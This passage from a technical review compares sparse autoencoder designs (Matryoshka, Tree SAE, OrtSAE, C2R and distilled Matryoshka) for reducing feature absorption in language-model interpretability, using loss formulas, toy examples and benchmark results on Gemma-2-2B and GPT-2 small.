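Matryoshka autoencoders leave the encoder free and change the loss instead. Bussmann and colleagues arrange the latents in nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the input without the latents outside it. For dictionary sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x - \hat{x}_{m_i}\|_2^2$$

plus the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents. Here $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents only. General features are useful on many inputs, so they tend to occupy the early latents.

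Suppose there are two nested dictionaries, with the "starts with S" latent in the inner one and the "short" latent outside it. On the token "short", with both features at strength 1, the errors are:

| Code | Inner dictionary writes | Inner error | Full error | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | "starts with S" | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Absorbed | Nothing | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Absorption still frees a place for another latent, but it now adds an error of 1 every time "short" appears. In the break-even calculation, each of the five example pairs absorbed once a freed place was worth more than a threshold, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.25. The inner loss raises each threshold by about 1. In the earlier TopK example, a freed place was worth at most 0.64, so none of the pairs would absorb if that place went to a latent outside the inner dictionary.

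Partial absorption can remain. If both levels have an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, then within the family from the absorption proof, the best $\delta$ for a strict hierarchy falls from 1 to $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the parent's latent would have the value 0.9 on "short" instead of 0. The protection against absorption disappears if both latents are in the same inner dictionary, because the child can then supply the parent's direction at every level.

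### How much Matryoshka training helps

Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on the same tree-structured data that had made their standard autoencoder absorb. The Matryoshka autoencoder's parent latents stayed active regardless of which child features were present, and its columns closely matched the true features.

They found the same contrast in a four-layer language model trained on children's stories. An autoencoder with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a version with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity also had latents for individual names, but its general latent for female words still fired on those names.

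The Matryoshka autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B had 65,536 latents in five nested dictionaries, the smallest with 2,048. At an L0 of 40, their absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. They used one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK used three. Their reconstructions explained slightly less of the variance, 70% instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

These rates appear to come from the December 2024 version of SAEBench, so they aren't directly comparable with later scores. In the final benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues put the advantage of hierarchical designs at 30 to 40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. Matryoshka led on absorption at L0 values from 40 to 200, with little loss as width grew. Above an L0 of 200, it often had no advantage on the benchmark's measures.

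This pattern suggests that a design whose absorption starts at 0.05 has a flatter curve than BatchTopK, because it has almost no room to fall. If BatchTopK starts at 0.49 and catches up at high L0, its absorption must fall much further. It is less clear whether the curve is also flatter in proportional terms, because a fall from 0.05 to 0.01 and a fall from 0.50 to 0.10 are both 80%.

Bussmann and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly by varying the strength of the inner losses. Giving the smaller dictionaries less weight improved prediction to about the level of BatchTopK but made absorption worse. Using three dictionaries instead of five had a similar effect, while using ten reduced absorption slightly but harmed reconstruction. These results fit the explanation, since absorption fell as the penalty for leaving a parent feature inactive rose.

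In another variant, they stopped the losses of larger dictionaries from changing the smaller dictionaries' reconstructions. This reduced absorption further at low L0, where pressure from the outer latents should be strongest. But it also worsened reconstruction and sparse probing performance, so they did not adopt it.

The results from GPT-2 small are mixed. In the layer 7 sweep in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Matryoshka had no clear advantage in full absorption of first-letter features at an L0 of 60, and its absorption rose steeply with L0. But at layer 5, *Tree SAE* found less absorption in Matryoshka than in TopK at every L0 from 32 to 80. Matryoshka's advantage at low L0 is well supported for Gemma-2-2B, but in other models it may depend on the layer, the measure or the training recipe.

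### Do narrow inner dictionaries damage the parent?

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka training replaces absorption with another fault. Its inner dictionaries are narrow autoencoders, which mix correlated features. The inner loss rewards the parent's latent for firing on "short", but also for predicting which children are present.

Their toy example has one parent, present on 25% of inputs, and three children, each present on 15% of the parent's cases. The inner dictionary contains only the parent's latent. If the inner loss alone shapes that latent, its best column is roughly

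$$f_1 + 0.15\,(f_2 + f_3 + f_4)$$

because 0.15 is the average amount of each child when the parent is present. When the parent appears alone, the output then contains 0.15 of three absent features, a squared error of about 0.07. Correcting this would take another active latent, which helps to explain why Matryoshka reconstructs less well. Tying the weights wouldn't prevent the mixing, because it changes the encoder and decoder in the same way.

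Chanin and colleagues point out that absorption subtracts the children's directions from the parent's encoder, while hedging adds them. They therefore multiplied the inner loss by a weight $\beta$ and looked for a value at which the two effects cancel. The parent's latent showed absorption with $\beta = 0$ and hedging with a very large $\beta$, but was almost perfect with $\beta = 0.25$.

The balance was less exact when the children had different frequencies. With children present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, the best single weight was about 0.17. The parent's latent then mixed in a little of the most common child and still showed slight absorption for the rarest. Most words each appear in only a small share of their first letter's cases, so a single weight could leave some absorption in the cases that the spelling test measures.

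They then tried this balancing on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using BatchTopK autoencoders with five nested dictionaries and an L0 of 40. Each inner dictionary's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger one's, and they trained ten autoencoders for each multiple. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the innermost dictionary a weight of 0.32, beat both the ordinary autoencoder and the standard Matryoshka one on sparse probing and feature splitting, while absorption remained low. It also did best on targeted probe perturbation, but Chanin's later audit found that measure unreliable.

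The objection is sound, but it isn't a reason to reject Matryoshka training. In a strict hierarchy, adding some of the child to the parent's encoder doesn't cause false positives, because the child never appears without the parent, whereas absorption makes the latent miss real cases. Mixing is more harmful when features are merely correlated, because the latent could fire on the wrong one. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka had the best sparse-probing scores in the usual L0 range, so the mixing did not cancel the overall benefit. The balancing experiment used only one L0, so it can't show whether a better balance changes the slope.

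### Tree SAE

*Tree SAE* builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder. It divides the latents into layers and assigns each latent in a later layer either to one parent in an earlier layer or to a root that is always on. A child can fire only if its parent does:

$$z_{\text{child}}^{*} = \begin{cases} z_{\text{child}} & \text{if } z_{\text{parent}}^{*} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If "short" is assigned to "starts with S", silencing the parent also silences the child and removes both directions from the output, so the absorbed code is impossible. But the rule only requires the parent's value to be above zero, so partial absorption could still leave the parent firing very weakly. The design discourages this by also requiring the early layers to reconstruct the input without the later ones, as in Matryoshka training.

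The autoencoder has to learn which latents to pair as parent and child. During training, an algorithm periodically finds children that have stopped firing and moves them to parents with a high accumulated reconstruction error per existing child. The assignments can be wrong, and some pairs in the trained trees fail the design's requirement that both columns align with the child's concept. Each latent also has only one direct parent, whereas "short" implies both "starts with S" and "adjective", so the rule directly protects only one of these unless the other is further up the same branch.

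The main tests used autoencoders with 24,576 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, at L0 values of 32, 48, 64 and 80. Throughout this range, trees with two or four layers had first-letter absorption close to Matryoshka's and lower than TopK's. They also reconstructed better than both, so reducing absorption doesn't always make reconstruction worse. Matching pursuit autoencoders, which are also meant to capture hierarchies, had more absorption than TopK.

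The trees had less absorption than TopK at all four settings. They may also reduce how much absorption rises as L0 falls. In a smaller test, they had less absorption than Matryoshka with 6,144 latents and an L0 of 8, but the two were about equal with 49,152 latents and an L0 of 64. Width and L0 changed together, so either could explain the difference.

Trees also tend to have more dead latents than the other designs, which could account for some of the improvement.

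### Penalising similar columns and freezing encoders

Another approach is to penalise the overlap that absorption produces between decoder columns, as OrtSAE does with an orthogonality penalty. But some real features may have similar directions, and the penalty would push their latents apart too.

*C2R* (2026) used SAEBench to compare OrtSAE with its own method, which adds to BatchTopK a penalty for inconsistency across samples, at matched L0 values of 60, 80, 100 and 120. C2R had the lowest absorption among the designs with high reconstruction quality, which included TopK, BatchTopK and OrtSAE but not Matryoshka. This is evidence that C2R reduces absorption at a given L0. Because the highest L0 tested was only twice the lowest, the comparison is a weak test of how absorption changes with L0.

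Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a wider range of target L0 values, from 20 to 640. They repeatedly trained Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and kept the latents that most affected the model's next-token predictions, which left a core of 197 latents. They then trained new autoencoders with the encoder weights of these latents frozen.

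Like tying, freezing should make absorption harder, because a frozen encoder can't learn to subtract a new child's direction. Freezing doesn't help if the encoder already had the gap when it was frozen, or if the parent's latent is outside the core. The new autoencoders matched or improved on ordinary Matryoshka autoencoders on several SAEBench measures, and absorption was among the clearest improvements.

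The main comparison didn't count the core latents towards the sparsity budget, which gave the new design an advantage at a given target. Martin-Linares and Ling therefore trained a second set in which all latents shared the same budget, and found similar overall trends. Their method reduces absorption even compared with a design that already resists it, but the reported gains don't establish that it makes the remaining absorption less sensitive to L0.
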